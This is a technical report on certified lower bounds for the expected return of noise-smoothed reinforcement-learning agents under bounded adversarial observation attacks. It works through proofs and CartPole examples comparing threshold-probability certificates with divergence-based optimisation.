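# Certified lower bounds on expected return in finite-horizon reinforcement learning: direct optimisation compared with threshold probabilities

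## What a lower bound on expected return promises

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to choose actions by trying them and collecting rewards. Small, deliberate changes to its input can make even a well-trained agent choose badly. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, tested this on a team of four simulated robots crossing a small grid. With unaltered observations, 95.8% of the robots reached their goals. When an attacker changed each entry of their observations by at most 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1, the success rate fell to 2.5%.

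A certified lower bound on expected return, or certificate for short, is a number with a proof that no attacker of limited strength can push the agent's average total reward below it. How useful a certificate is depends on what it covers.

### The episode, the return and the attack

In CartPole, a standard small test problem, a cart runs along a track with a pole balanced on top. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed). It then takes an action, pushing the cart left or right. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. The agent earns one point for each step on which the pole stays up.

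An episode is one run of the game, and it ends when the pole falls or after 200 steps. "Finite horizon" means that episodes have a maximum length, T. The return, J, is the total reward of the episode, so in CartPole it lies between a = 0 and b = 200. The same policy earns different returns on different runs because of chance, such as variation in the starting position. The usual measure of a policy's quality is its expected return E[J], the average return over all possible runs.

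The attacker in this problem cannot touch the cart or the pole. It can only falsify what the agent observes. At step t the true observation is oₜ, the attacker adds a perturbation εₜ, and the policy acts on oₜ + εₜ. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, let the attacker choose each perturbation after seeing everything that has happened so far, and limit only the total size of the perturbations over the episode:

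√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + … + ‖ε_T‖²) ≤ B

Here ‖εₜ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of εₜ, and B is the attacker's budget. The attacker may spread the budget evenly across observations or use all of it on the one observation where a wrong push would end the episode. The certification problem is to prove a lower bound on the minimum of E[J] over all attacks within the budget. We use a bound because nobody can compute the minimum itself for a realistic network. Zero is always a valid bound for CartPole, but it is useless, so the difficulty is in proving a higher one.

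The main CartPole agent of Kumar and colleagues acts on the five latest observations at once. The attacker perturbs each observation only when it first arrives, and the perturbed version stays in the agent's input for the following steps. Each perturbation counts against the attacker's budget only once, although it can affect several actions.

The square-root formula above is the l2 norm of the attack. If the entries of all the perturbations in an episode are put into one list, the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, the l1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, and the l0 norm is the number of nonzero entries. An attack that adds 0.1 to the pole's angle at four steps has an l2 size of 0.2, an l1 size of 0.4 and an l0 size of 4. An attack that adds 0.2 at a single step has the same l2 size, but an l1 size of 0.2 and an l0 size of 1. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues,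 2023) uses the l0 norm for attacks on the agent's actions, where it counts the steps at which the attacker replaces the chosen action with another.

Many papers limit the perturbation at each step separately, so their limits need converting to a budget for the whole episode. If each perturbation has an l2 size of at most ε, the perturbations over an episode of T steps have a combined l2 size of at most ε√T. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses this conversion in its bounds. A limit of 0.01 per step becomes a budget of about 0.14 over 200 steps. Ahmed's figure of 0.20 is in a different norm, l∞, which is the size of the largest single entry. Changing all four CartPole numbers by 0.05 at each of 200 steps gives a perturbation with an l∞ size of 0.05 and an l2 size of 0.05 × √800, or about 1.41.

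### Why random noise makes a proof possible

Neural networks can change their answers abruptly. A policy might push left at every pole angle near the true one except in a range a thousandth of a degree wide, and an attacker who found that range could cause a wrong push using almost none of the attack budget. Tests on thousands of inputs could miss it. Ruling it out would require analysing the network's weights, which scales badly. Wu and colleagues, for example, left one defence of this type out of their Atari experiments because it works only when observations have few dimensions.

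Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem with a smoothed policy. The agent adds fresh noise δₜ to each observation before passing it to the network, so the network acts on oₜ + εₜ + δₜ. The entries of δₜ are independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

When σ = 0.2, the network's input for a single reading follows a bell curve centred on the true value. An attacker who adds 0.1 to the reading shifts that curve by 0.1, and the shifted and original curves share about 80% of their area. Whatever the network does with its input, the attack can therefore change the probability that it pushes left by at most 0.197, the area of either curve outside the overlap. The sliver no longer matters, because a noisy reading almost never lands in it.

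The figure of 0.197 depends only on the ratio of the shift to the noise, 0.1 / 0.2, and not on the network. For a whole episode, the corresponding quantity is the attack ratio r = B/σ. An episode needs a separate proof from a single reading, because an adaptive attacker can react to noise that the agent has already drawn. Given that proof, certification needs only the smoothed agent's returns from many attack-free episodes and a calculation of how far an attack of ratio r could lower their average. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) calls this kind of verification black-box because it requires no knowledge of the model's parameters. It also requires no equations for the cart and pole.

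### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Papers on attacked agents use the word "robust" for claims of very different strength.

The most demanding guarantee is the per-action one, under which no perturbation below a certain size changes the agent's action at a given observation. It applies to a smoothed policy that tries many noisy copies of each observation and takes the action chosen most often. An agent that draws noise once per step, as in Kumar and colleagues' method, acts partly at random, so it has no single action to preserve. If the most frequent action has probability p among the noisy copies, it remains the most frequent under every perturbation of l2 size up to σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.9, that radius is about 0.26. Wu and colleagues point out that in a deterministic environment, an attacker who stays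 below the smallest radius along the episode changes no action, so the return is unchanged.

The problem is the word "smallest". Suppose an attacker's budget is enough to flip only one action in CartPole, at step 50, when the pole is almost upright. The per-action guarantee for the episode is then false, and by itself it implies nothing about the return. But the flip may barely reduce the expected return. Suppose the agent corrects the wrong push and survives all 200 steps in 98% of episodes, and in the other 2% the pole falls at once, for a return of 50. The expected return under attack is 0.98 × 200 + 0.02 × 50 = 197, so a certified lower bound of 190 on the expected return would still be true.

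Kumar and colleagues make the same point with the video game Pong, where the agent's moves matter much more when the ball is close to the paddle than when it is flying away. Their method certifies the total reward directly and lets individual actions change. Because the attacker chooses when to act, a whole-episode guarantee must also cover an action flipped just as the pole is about to tip. This guarantee is a weaker claim about behaviour than the per-action guarantee, but usually a more useful one about results. It also extends to tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to accelerate, where almost any perturbation changes the action slightly.

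Wu and colleagues extend per-action reasoning to cases where some actions can change. Their algorithm follows every sequence of actions that the attacker could induce and finds the lowest return among them. This result is stronger than any statement about average return, but it holds only for one starting state, and the search time grows exponentially in the worst case.

A probability guarantee concerns the whole episode and has the form "under any allowed attack, the return is at least 150 with probability at least 0.9". Wu and colleagues call theirs a percentile bound. The "reward lower bound" of Sun and colleagues is also a probability guarantee, although the name suggests a bound on the average. The rest of this report is about expected-return guarantees, which have the form "under any allowed attack, the average return is at least 135".

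Each guarantee implies something about the other, but not much. Since returns in CartPole are never negative, the probability guarantee just given implies an average of at least 0.9 × 150 = 135. But an agent can also average 135 by scoring 200 in two thirds of its episodes and dropping the pole almost at once in the rest. The mean is therefore not enough for someone who cares about rare disasters, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) replaces it with an exponential utility, while keeping the finite horizon and the Gaussian noise.

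The weakest claim is that the policy survived the attacks tried against it. Such a test gives an upper bound on the worst-case return, since a better attack can only lower the result, and researchers keep finding better attacks. Sun and colleagues trained a smoothed agent that scored 34.0 on the Atari game Freeway without an attack and 32.0 under a standard one. It scored 6.6 under an attack they designed to account for the smoothing noise, with the same perturbation limit. On another game, RoadRunner, the score fell from 17,740 under the standard attack to zero under the new one.

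A more intensive attack does not reliably do more damage. At the limit of 0.20, Ahmed's one-step attack cut the unprotected robots' success rate to 2.5%, whereas a ten-step search, restarted five times with the worst result kept, left it at 72.5%. The longer search alone would have made the policy look fairly robust. Ahmed does not present the reported figures as a true worst case. Earlier work has the same weakness. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes early defences that failed against stronger attacks, and *RoAd-RL* (2026), which presents a software library for such tests, cites inconsistent evaluation protocols as its motivation.

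A certified lower bound holds for every attack it covers, so there is no need to keep searching for stronger ones among them. For CartPole and a version of Pong that ends after one point, Kumar and colleagues proved lower bounds for their smoothed agents that exceed the average returns they measured for undefended agents under a practical attack. If anything, this comparison favours the undefended agents, because a stronger attack could reduce their returns further.

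### What the number leaves out

A certificate applies only to the policy run with noise. Ahmed computed per-action radii for the path-finding robots, but adding noise at run time cut their clean success rate to about 65%. The recommended version therefore runs without noise, so it has no guarantee. Ahmed treats the radii as a check on how smooth the trained policy is, which seems right.

Smoothing can severely reduce an agent's clean performance. Sun and colleagues scaled the scores of a standard Atari agent so that its clean average was 1.000, and found that smoothing it at test time alone reduced the score to 0.424. With a trained component that removes noise from the observation before the network acts, their smoothed agent reached 0.989. Kumar and colleagues likewise train their agents with noise from the start. Even so, a larger σ makes observations noisier as it reduces the attack ratio,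 and a certificate can only start from the return that the noisy agent earns when it is not under attack.

A certificate also holds only for a given budget and type of attacker. One for B = 0.2 gives no assurance about an attacker with B = 0.3, or about one who shakes the cart. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their percentile and average bounds do not cover an adaptive attacker, while Kumar and colleagues' bounds do.

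Certifiers estimate the agent's clean behaviour from a finite sample (10,000 episodes in Kumar and colleagues' experiments) and report bounds at 95% confidence, or 99% in Mu and colleagues' work. A confidence of 95% means that if someone repeated the entire procedure many times with fresh episodes, at most about one in twenty of the resulting bounds would be too high. It does not mean that the agent does well in 95% of episodes.

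A low certificate is poor evidence that an agent is fragile. When Kumar and colleagues attacked their own smoothed agents, the agents' return fell much less than the certificates allowed, but the experiment did not show whether the bounds were loose or the attack was weak. How much a tighter analysis could narrow that gap depends partly on the method used to calculate the bound.

Kumar and colleagues estimate how often the return exceeds each of many thresholds, bound how far an attack can lower each of those probabilities, and add up the results. Mu and colleagues use convex optimisation to search directly for the lowest average return among all distributions of episodes close enough to the one without an attack.

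## Why an adaptive attack is no worse than one shift of the noise

Smoothing first produced guarantees for image classifiers, which receive one input and give one answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee for normal noise and used it to certify 49% accuracy on ImageNet photographs against perturbations of l2 size below 0.5. Under this guarantee, an answer with probability s on the clean image has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − r) on the perturbed one, where r is the size of the perturbation divided by σ.

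We can treat a CartPole episode as one long input of 800 numbers (four for each of 200 steps) and apply the same formula if the attacker fixes all 200 perturbations before the episode starts. An adaptive attacker, however, can choose them during the episode.

### What goes wrong at the second step

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a two-step episode with fixed true observations. At the first step, the noisy reading follows a bell curve with or without the attack, just as for an image. The agent's action then reveals something about the noise it drew, and the attacker can use this to choose the second perturbation.

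A small game shows how much adapting can help an attacker. Suppose the true reading is 0 at both steps. The agent pushes right if the noisy reading is positive and left if it is negative, and it earns a reward of 1 if both pushes go the same way. Without an attack, it succeeds half the time. Let σ = 0.2 and B = 0.1, so r = 0.5. An attacker who fixes both perturbations in advance does best by splitting the budget equally and shifting the two readings in opposite directions, which lowers the success probability to 0.462. An adaptive attacker leaves the first reading alone, watches the first push, and then shifts the second reading by 0.1 towards the opposite push, which lowers the success probability to 0.309.

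If we plot the two noisy readings against each other, the clean episodes form a round cloud centred on the origin. The adaptive attack splits this cloud into left and right halves and shifts one up and the other down. The classifier proof does not cover this case because it requires the attacked cloud to be a shifted copy of the original.

The classifier formula, however, gives Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.5) − 0.5) = 0.309 for this game, exactly what the adaptive attacker achieved. Kumar and colleagues proved that no adaptive attack on any game can go below the value the formula gives.

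### The event that an attack damages most

The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about telling two distributions apart. Let z be the full record of an episode: the true observations, the actions, and the offset ηₜ = εₜ + δₜ that the attacker and the noise together add at each step. Its density is p(z) without the attack and q(z) with it.

Suppose all we know about an event is that its clean probability is at least s. How unlikely can the attack make it? To build the worst case, sort all possible records by the ratio q(z)/p(z), start with the lowest, and keep adding records until their total clean probability reaches s. In symbols, the worst-case event is

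Γ = {z : q(z) ≤ κ p(z)}, with κ chosen so that p(Γ) = s,

and the lemma states that q(A) ≥ q(Γ) for every event A with p(A) ≥ s. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) gives the same idea for classifiers: the least robust model gives its answer on the inputs that are likely under noise around the clean input but unlikely around the perturbed one.

The proof is an exchange argument. The records in A but not in Γ have a ratio above κ, so their attacked probability is at least κ times their clean probability. For the records in Γ but not in A, the attacked probability is at most κ times the clean probability. Since A has at least as much clean probability as Γ, replacing Γ with A cannot lower the attacked probability.

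For an episode, the ratio turns out to be simple. The cart, the pole and the network respond to the offset ηₜ, and it makes no difference to them how much of it came from the attacker. The terms that describe their behaviour are therefore the same in p and q, and they cancel. What remains is

ln(q(z)/p(z)) = Σₜ (2ηₜ·εₜ − ‖εₜ‖²) / 2σ²

This cancellation makes a black-box certificate possible. The environment does not have to be Markovian, so the next state can depend on earlier states and actions as well as the current ones.

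The remaining obstacle is that εₜ can depend in a complicated way on everything that happened before step t. The shape of the set Γ can then be so complicated that computing q(Γ) directly may be infeasible.

### Simplifying the attacker

Kumar and colleagues get around this by replacing the attacker, step by step, with simpler attackers that do at least as much harm in the worst case.

The argument begins with attackers who randomise. An attacker might toss a fair coin to choose between two perturbations. If an event has probability 0.70 under the first and 0.60 under the second, the coin toss gives it probability 0.65, while always choosing the second gives 0.60. An average is never below its smallest member, so for any given event, some attacker who never randomises lowers the probability at least as much.

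Such an attacker loses nothing by using the whole budget. With everything before the last noise draw held fixed, the last offset is normal, centred on zero without the attack and on ε_T with it. The worst-case event is then a half-space containing the offsets whose component in the direction of ε_T lies below some cutoff. Lengthening ε_T moves the attacked centre further in that direction, so the event's probability under attack can only fall.

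The attacker chooses the last perturbation after seeing the previous noise draw, but only its direction can depend on that draw, because its size equals whatever the previous perturbation left of the budget. The direction does not affect the worst case, because the noise has the same spread in every direction. If we rotate the shift, the worst-case half-space rotates with it and both of its probabilities stay the same.

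We can therefore point the last perturbation in a fixed direction, say along the first coordinate. The attacker has then chosen the last two perturbations before the agent draws either noise vector, so together they are an ordinary shift of a longer list of independent normal variables. By Pythagoras, the length of that shift is √(‖ε_{T−1}‖² + ‖ε_T‖²). A perturbation of 0.06 followed by one of 0.08 has the same worst case as a perturbation of 0.10 at the earlier step and none at the later one.

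Repeating the merge from the end of the episode back to the beginning reduces the attack to a single shift of size B in the first coordinate of the first observation. The merges change the worst-case event but not its probability with or without the attack.

### An independent proof, and why the noise must be normal

The written proof is loose in places. For example, it describes the probability of a half-space as proportional to a distance, when the distance determines the probability through Φ. The result does not rest on this proof alone, because two other groups proved the same fact in differential privacy, the study of how much noisy statistics reveal about the people in a data set. In that setting, the adaptive attacker corresponds to an analyst who picks each question after seeing the earlier answers.

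The proof by Smith and Thakurta (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy*, is short. They show that a single noisy number contains enough information to simulate the whole exchange. Take units in which σ = 1 and B = 1, and suppose the attacker plans a perturbation of 0.6 followed by one of +0.8 or −0.8, depending on what happens at the first step. Let W be a normal variable with variance 1, centred on 0 if there is no attack and on 1 if there is. Let V be independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Then we can simulate the episode's offsets as

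η₁ = 0.6W + 0.8V
η₂ = ±(0.8W − 0.6V)

and the attacker can choose the sign after seeing η₁. The two pieces of noise are independent with variance 1, as they should be. If W is centred on 0, both offsets are centred on 0. If W is centred on 1, they are centred on 0.6 and ±0.8.

Someone who knows only W can therefore generate the episode without knowing whether an attack is under way. Any event in the episode depends on the attack only through W, so the attack cannot change the event's probability by more than a single shift of W could. Smith and Thakurta extend the construction to any number of steps.

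Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela (2022) proved the theorem differently in *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy*. They defined a running quantity that combines the evidence of an attack so far with the remaining budget, and showed that its expected value never rises as the exchange goes on.

Both proofs depend on a special property of normal noise. Each attack plan has a curve that gives the lowest probability to which it can push an event of clean probability s. With normal noise, the curve for a larger budget lies below the curve for a smaller one at every s between 0 and 1, so only the size of the attacker's remaining budget matters. With other kinds of noise, the curves of two plans can cross, because one plan does more damage to likely events and the other to unlikely ones. An adaptive attacker can then choose between the plans based on the noise already drawn,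 and do more harm than either plan would alone.

In *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) construct an example of this failure using normal noise combined with random sampling of the data. They find that such crossings are also common with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than normal noise. Anyone who smooths a policy with a different distribution cannot replace Φ in the formula and assume it still covers adaptive attacks.

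The theorem also places two conditions on the attacker. The attacker must choose εₜ before the agent draws δₜ, because an attacker who saw the current noise could cancel part of it. The attack must also stay within the budget in every episode, because a limit on the average attack size across episodes would allow very large attacks in a few of them.

### The worst-case curve

What remains is a calculation with one normal variable. The ratio q/p increases with the shifted coordinate, so the worst-case event is that this coordinate of the offset stays below a cutoff c. Its clean probability is Φ(c/σ), and setting this equal to s gives c = σΦ⁻¹(s). The attack moves the centre from 0 to B, so the attacked probability is Φ((c − B)/σ). In terms of the attack ratio r, this is the worst-case curve:

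G(s) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − r)

Suppose a smoothed CartPole agent keeps the pole up for all 200 steps in 95% of clean episodes, and r = 0.5. Since Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, the probability that it does so under any allowed attack is at least Φ(1.645 − 0.5) = 0.874. If the clean probability is 0.8, the lower bound is Φ(0.842 − 0.5) = 0.634.

| Clean probability s | G(s) for r = 0.5 | G(s) for r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
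| 0.99 | 0.966 | 0.908 |
| 0.95 | 0.874 | 0.741 |
| 0.80 | 0.634 | 0.437 |
| 0.50 | 0.309 | 0.159 |
| 0.20 | 0.090 | 0.033 |

An attack can only slightly lower the probability of an event that is nearly certain. For r = 0.5, the largest possible loss is 0.197, at a clean probability of about 0.6. The limit for a single reading was the same, so in the worst case an attacker gains nothing from having 200 steps instead of one. Applying the theorem to the complementary event shows that no attack can raise a clean probability of s above Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + r).

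G is the best possible lower bound that uses only the event's clean probability. Kumar and colleagues show this with a one-step game in which only action 1 earns the reward. The agent takes action 1 if the first coordinate of its noisy observation is at most a cutoff, and action 2 otherwise. Let the true reading be 0 and σ = 0.2. A cutoff of 0.329 gives the agent a success probability of 0.95. If an attacker adds 0.1 to the reading, the agent succeeds only when the noise is at most 0.229, which has probability G(0.95) = 0.874.

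A real attacker may still do better by waiting than by attacking at the first step. In the game with two pushes, using the entire budget on the first reading achieves nothing. It makes one first push more likely than the other, but the second push still matches it half the time. The attack that reaches 0.309 uses the entire budget on the second reading. The proof matches that attack with a first-step attack on a *different* event that has the same clean probability. Kumar and colleagues state that the first-step attacker is not the strongest one for games in general. Their experimental attack instead saves budget by perturbing an observation only when, by the network's estimates, a wrong action there would greatly reduce the return.

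### From events to divergences

A certificate built from threshold probabilities can use G directly, because "the return is at least x" is an event. The optimisation method instead needs a limit on how far the whole attacked distribution q can be from the clean distribution p. It measures this distance with an f-divergence, the average under p of f(q/p), where f is convex and f(1) = 0.

The link between the two is the hockey-stick divergence. For a chosen number λ, it adds up the amount by which q exceeds λp:

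H_λ(q‖p) = ∫ max(q(z) − λp(z), 0) dz = max over events A of [q(A) − λp(A)]

The maximum is reached by the event that contains exactly the records with q(z) > λp(z). (For λ below 1, Mu and colleagues subtract 1 − λ, so that the divergence is zero when q = p.) Since the right-hand side involves only probabilities of events, the theorem bounds it. An event with clean probability s has attacked probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + r), and choosing the s that maximises the difference gives

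H_λ(q‖p) ≤ Φ(r/2 − (ln λ)/r) − λΦ(−r/2 − (ln λ)/r)

The right-hand side is the hockey-stick divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 and means r apart, in the form that Koskela and colleagues give. For r = 0.5, it is 0.197 at λ = 1, where it equals the total variation distance, and 0.026 at λ = 2.

An error in this limit can make a certificate invalid, because the search might then leave out the true attacked distribution. Li, Panda and Xiang's *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* prints (ln λ)/(2B) in place of σ(ln λ)/B, or equivalently (ln λ)/r. The two agree only when σ = 0.5 or λ = 1. With σ = 0.2, B = 0.1 and λ = 2, the printed formula gives a limit of about 0.0004 instead of 0.026. This may be a misprint, but implementations should use σ(ln λ)/B.

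All other f-divergences follow from the hockey-sticks. The graph of max(x − λ, 0) is flat up to λ and then rises in a straight line, which is where the name comes from. Any smooth convex function can be built from a straight line and many such bends, with weight f″(λ) on the bend at λ. The straight line contributes nothing to the divergence, because the average of q/p under p is always 1. *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) gives the resulting formula for twice-differentiable f, and *Hockey stick f-divergences* (2026) removes the need for differentiability. With the hockey-sticks adjusted to be zero when q = p, it reads

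D_f(q‖p) = ∫₀^∞ f″(λ) [H_λ(q‖p) − max(1 − λ, 0)] dλ

The weights are never negative because f is convex. So if an attack cannot raise any hockey-stick divergence above its value for two normal distributions r apart, it cannot raise any f-divergence above its value for those distributions either. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where f(x) = x ln x, that value is r²/2, or 0.125 when r = 0.5. For the chi-squared divergence, where f(x) = (x − 1)², it is exp(r²) − 1, or 0.284 for the same r.

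This settles a point that the papers on the optimisation method leave unclear. Mu and colleagues allocate the whole budget to the first coordinate "to simplify the analysis". Li and colleagues present this as an assumption that the attacker perturbs only the initial state, and justify it by arguing that an early perturbation affects everything that follows. Under that assumption, every term in q/p except the one for the first observation cancels, so the divergence for the episode reduces to the divergence for a single observation.

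With an l2 budget and normal noise, this does not have to be assumed, because every adaptive attack within the budget produces a distribution q that satisfies the divergence limit, whenever the attack occurs. Budgets in other norms must be converted to l2 before the same argument applies. If this were only an assumption, the certificates would be worth much less, since they would cover an attacker who interferes once at the start but not one who waits until the pole is about to tip. Arguing that early perturbations have lasting effects would not justify the assumption, because in the game with two pushes an early perturbation does no damage.

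## Certificates built from threshold probabilities

Expected return is an average, and any average can be written as a sum of probabilities. The worst-case curve G limits how far an attack can lower each of these probabilities.

### Writing the average as a sum of events

In CartPole, the return is the number of steps the agent survives, up to 200. The expected return is therefore the sum of the threshold probabilities S(1) to S(200), where S(x) is the probability without attack that the return is at least x.

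When the return can take any value between a floor a and a ceiling b, an integral replaces the sum. Take one episode with return J. The statement "J is at least x" is true for every x from a up to J and false for every x above J, so it is true over a stretch of length J − a. In symbols,

J = a + ∫ₐᵇ 1[J ≥ x] dx

where 1[J ≥ x] equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false. Averaging both sides over all episodes gives

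E[J] = a + ∫ₐᵇ S(x) dx

Kumar and colleagues use an equivalent formula, written in terms of the probability that the return is at most x.

The identity also holds under attack, with the attacked threshold probabilities in place of S(x). No attack of ratio r can push those below G(S(x)), so the expected return under any allowed attack is at least

a + ∫ₐᵇ G(S(x)) dx

This is the threshold-based certificate. It covers adaptive attackers because G does.

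For a worked example, suppose a smoothed CartPole agent scores 200 in 80% of its episodes, 100 in 15% and 0 in 5%, and let r = 0.5. The return is at least x with probability 0.95 for every x up to 100, and with probability 0.80 for every x between 100 and 200. Without an attack, the expected return is 100 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.80 = 175. Since G(0.95) = 0.8739 and G(0.80) = 0.6337, the certificate is

100 × 0.8739 + 100 × 0.6337 = 150.75

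An attacker with this budget can therefore lower the agent's average return by at most 24.25 points. This calculation assumes that S(x) is known exactly. In practice, certifiers estimate S(x) from sampled episodes and put a lower confidence limit into G instead.

### Where to put the thresholds

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) devised this method for image classifiers in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*. A classifier usually gives each class a confidence score between 0 and 1. Ordinary smoothing counts only which class scores highest on each noisy copy of the image, so a top score of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99. They certified the average score instead, to keep the confidence information.

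Their version uses a finite list of thresholds, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, between a and b:

a + (x₁ − a) G(S(x₁)) + (x₂ − x₁) G(S(x₂)) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) G(S(xₙ))

S(x) never increases as x rises, so between two neighbouring thresholds it is lowest at the upper one. The sum uses that lowest value for the whole interval and counts nothing above xₙ. It is therefore a valid lower bound, but poorly placed thresholds can leave it far below the expected return.

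In the worked example, thresholds at 100 and 200 give the full 150.75. The theorem keeps xₙ strictly below b, but a threshold at b, here 200, is also valid because the probability that the return is at least 200 can be bounded in the same way. A single threshold at 200 gives 200 × 0.6337 = 126.7. Thresholds at 50, 100 and 150 give only 119.1, because the sum omits everything between 150 and 200.

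If the thresholds are d points apart and the last one is at b, this loss is at most d. On each stretch between thresholds, the sum loses at most d times the fall in G(S(x)) across that stretch, and these falls add up to at most 1. In CartPole, where returns are whole numbers, a threshold at every whole number loses nothing.

In the 2020 experiments, Kumar and colleagues sorted the sampled scores and spaced the thresholds so that equal numbers of samples fell between them. A certifier can instead put a threshold at every distinct return in the sample. The estimated S(x) changes only at those values, so the finite sum equals the integral. With 10,000 episodes this takes at most 10,000 evaluations of G, which is negligible computation compared with running the episodes, so there is little reason to use coarser thresholds.

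### What the mean alone can guarantee

A simpler certificate needs only the average return without attack. First rescale that average to lie between 0 and 1:

m = (E[J] − a) / (b − a)

The mean-only bound is then

a + (b − a) G(m)

Kumar and colleagues prove this bound for classifier scores, as a baseline for their threshold method. To see why it also holds for returns, suppose that after each episode a number is drawn uniformly between a and b, and the agent wins if its return is at least that number. In CartPole, a return of 150 wins 75% of the time. The probability of winning over all episodes equals the rescaled average return, which is m without an attack. Since G also applies to events that involve this kind of extra randomness, an attack cannot push the probability of winning, and therefore the rescaled average return, below G(m).

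For the agent in the worked example, m = 175/200 = 0.875 and G(0.875) = 0.7423, so the mean-only bound is 148.45, which is 2.3 points below the threshold-based certificate. The mean-only bound must also hold for an agent that averages 175 by scoring 200 in 87.5% of its episodes and 0 in the rest. The threshold probabilities rule that agent out, because the real one scores 0 in only 5% of episodes.

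The difference can be much larger. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose score for the top class is 0.55 on every noisy copy of an image. The mean-only bound must also hold for a classifier that scores 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest. For r = 0.5, the bound on the average score is therefore only G(0.55) = 0.354. The bound falls below one half, the score that ensures the class stays on top, as soon as r exceeds 0.126.

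Knowing the full distribution of scores gives a much higher lower bound. Without an attack, the score is at least 0.55 with probability 1. This stays true under attack, because shifting normal noise can make some noisy inputs more likely but cannot produce any that were impossible before. The certificate is therefore 0.55 for an attack of any size.

The next table compares four CartPole agents that all average 175 without an attack. The mean-only bound is 148.45 for each of them.

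| Return without attack | Threshold-based certificate, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Always 175 | 175.00 |
| 200 or 150, with probability 0.5 each | 165.43 |
| 200, 100 or 0, with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 | 150.75 |
| 200 or 0, with probabilities 0.875 and 0.125 | 148.45 |

The more consistent agents have higher certificates. The agent in the worked example gains little from its distribution because most of its returns are at either extreme.

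With exact probabilities, the threshold-based certificate is never below the mean-only bound. The slope of G at s is exp(rΦ⁻¹(s) − r²/2), which increases with s, so G is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over several points is at least its value at their average. In the worked example, the average of G(0.95) and G(0.80) is 0.754, while G(0.875) is 0.742. The two bounds are equal only when S(x) is the same at every threshold between a and b, meaning every return is either a or b. This holds in one-point Pong, where the agent either wins or loses, so Kumar and colleagues apply G to the agent's probability of winning.

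Sampling error can upset this ordering, because the two methods estimate different quantities. In 2020 experiments on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues certified clearly more images with thresholds than with the mean alone. On CIFAR-10 they also gave the mean-only method an unfair advantage by not correcting its sample average for error. The threshold method still did better in most but not all cases.

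In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) found a similar benefit in conformal prediction, where a classifier outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. An earlier method used the mean-only bound to protect these sets against attack. Replacing it with the threshold bound gave smaller, more informative sets with the same guarantee. They describe both bounds as searches for the worst possible score function. The mean-only search covers every function with the observed mean, while the threshold search covers only those that also match the observed distribution. Adding a true constraint can raise the minimum but cannot lower it.

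The bound on average return by Wu and colleagues uses even less information. It relies on Lipschitz continuity, here a fixed limit on how fast the average can fall as the attack grows. With normal noise, the smallest limit that holds for every policy is (b − a)/√(2π) per unit of r. Even with that limit, the bound for the agent in the worked example would be 175 − 39.9 = 135.1. The average can fall that fast only near the middle of the range, and this agent's average stays well above the middle.

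### A single attack can reach every minimum

The threshold-based certificate minimises each threshold probability separately, but an attacker has to choose one attack for the whole episode. The attack that best prevents a return of 100 might not best prevent a return of 200. If the two always conflicted, no attack could bring the average return down to the certified bound, and a better calculation could raise that bound. Mu and colleagues make a related criticism, arguing that splitting the reward into thresholds loses "essential information" about it.

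The minima need not conflict. The one-step game that attains G for a single event also works for all thresholds at once if it pays less the higher the noisy reading is. Let the true reading be 0, and let W be the noisy reading divided by σ, so that W is a standard normal variable when there is no attack. The return is the largest x for which

W ≤ Φ⁻¹(S(x))

The return is then at least x exactly when this inequality holds, which happens with probability S(x). So when there is no attack, the return has the required distribution, whichever S we started with.

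If an attacker adds B to the reading, W rises by r. The return is then at least x only if the noise alone, divided by σ, is at most Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − r, which has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − r) = G(S(x)). Since this holds for every x at once, the attacked average is exactly a + ∫ₐᵇ G(S(x)) dx. The minima can all occur together because the events are nested (a return of at least 200 is also a return of at least 100) and the same shift is the worst one for each.

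For the worked example with σ = 0.2 and B = 0.1, the game pays 200 if the noisy reading is at most 0.168, 100 if it is between 0.168 and 0.329, and 0 if it is higher. The attack changes the probabilities as follows:

| Return | Probability without attack | Probability under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.800 | 0.634 |
| 100 | 0.150 | 0.240 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.126 |

The average under attack is 150.75, which equals the certificate. Kumar and colleagues describe the same construction for classifiers, with a score that falls in steps along the direction of the attack.

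So the criticism by Mu and colleagues applies to coarse thresholds but not to the method itself. The values of S(x) at all thresholds determine the distribution of returns, and treating them separately does not weaken the certificate. A higher certificate would need information beyond that distribution and the attack ratio, such as how the cart and pole move. The real CartPole may well be much harder to attack than the one-step game, but the returns alone are not enough to establish that.

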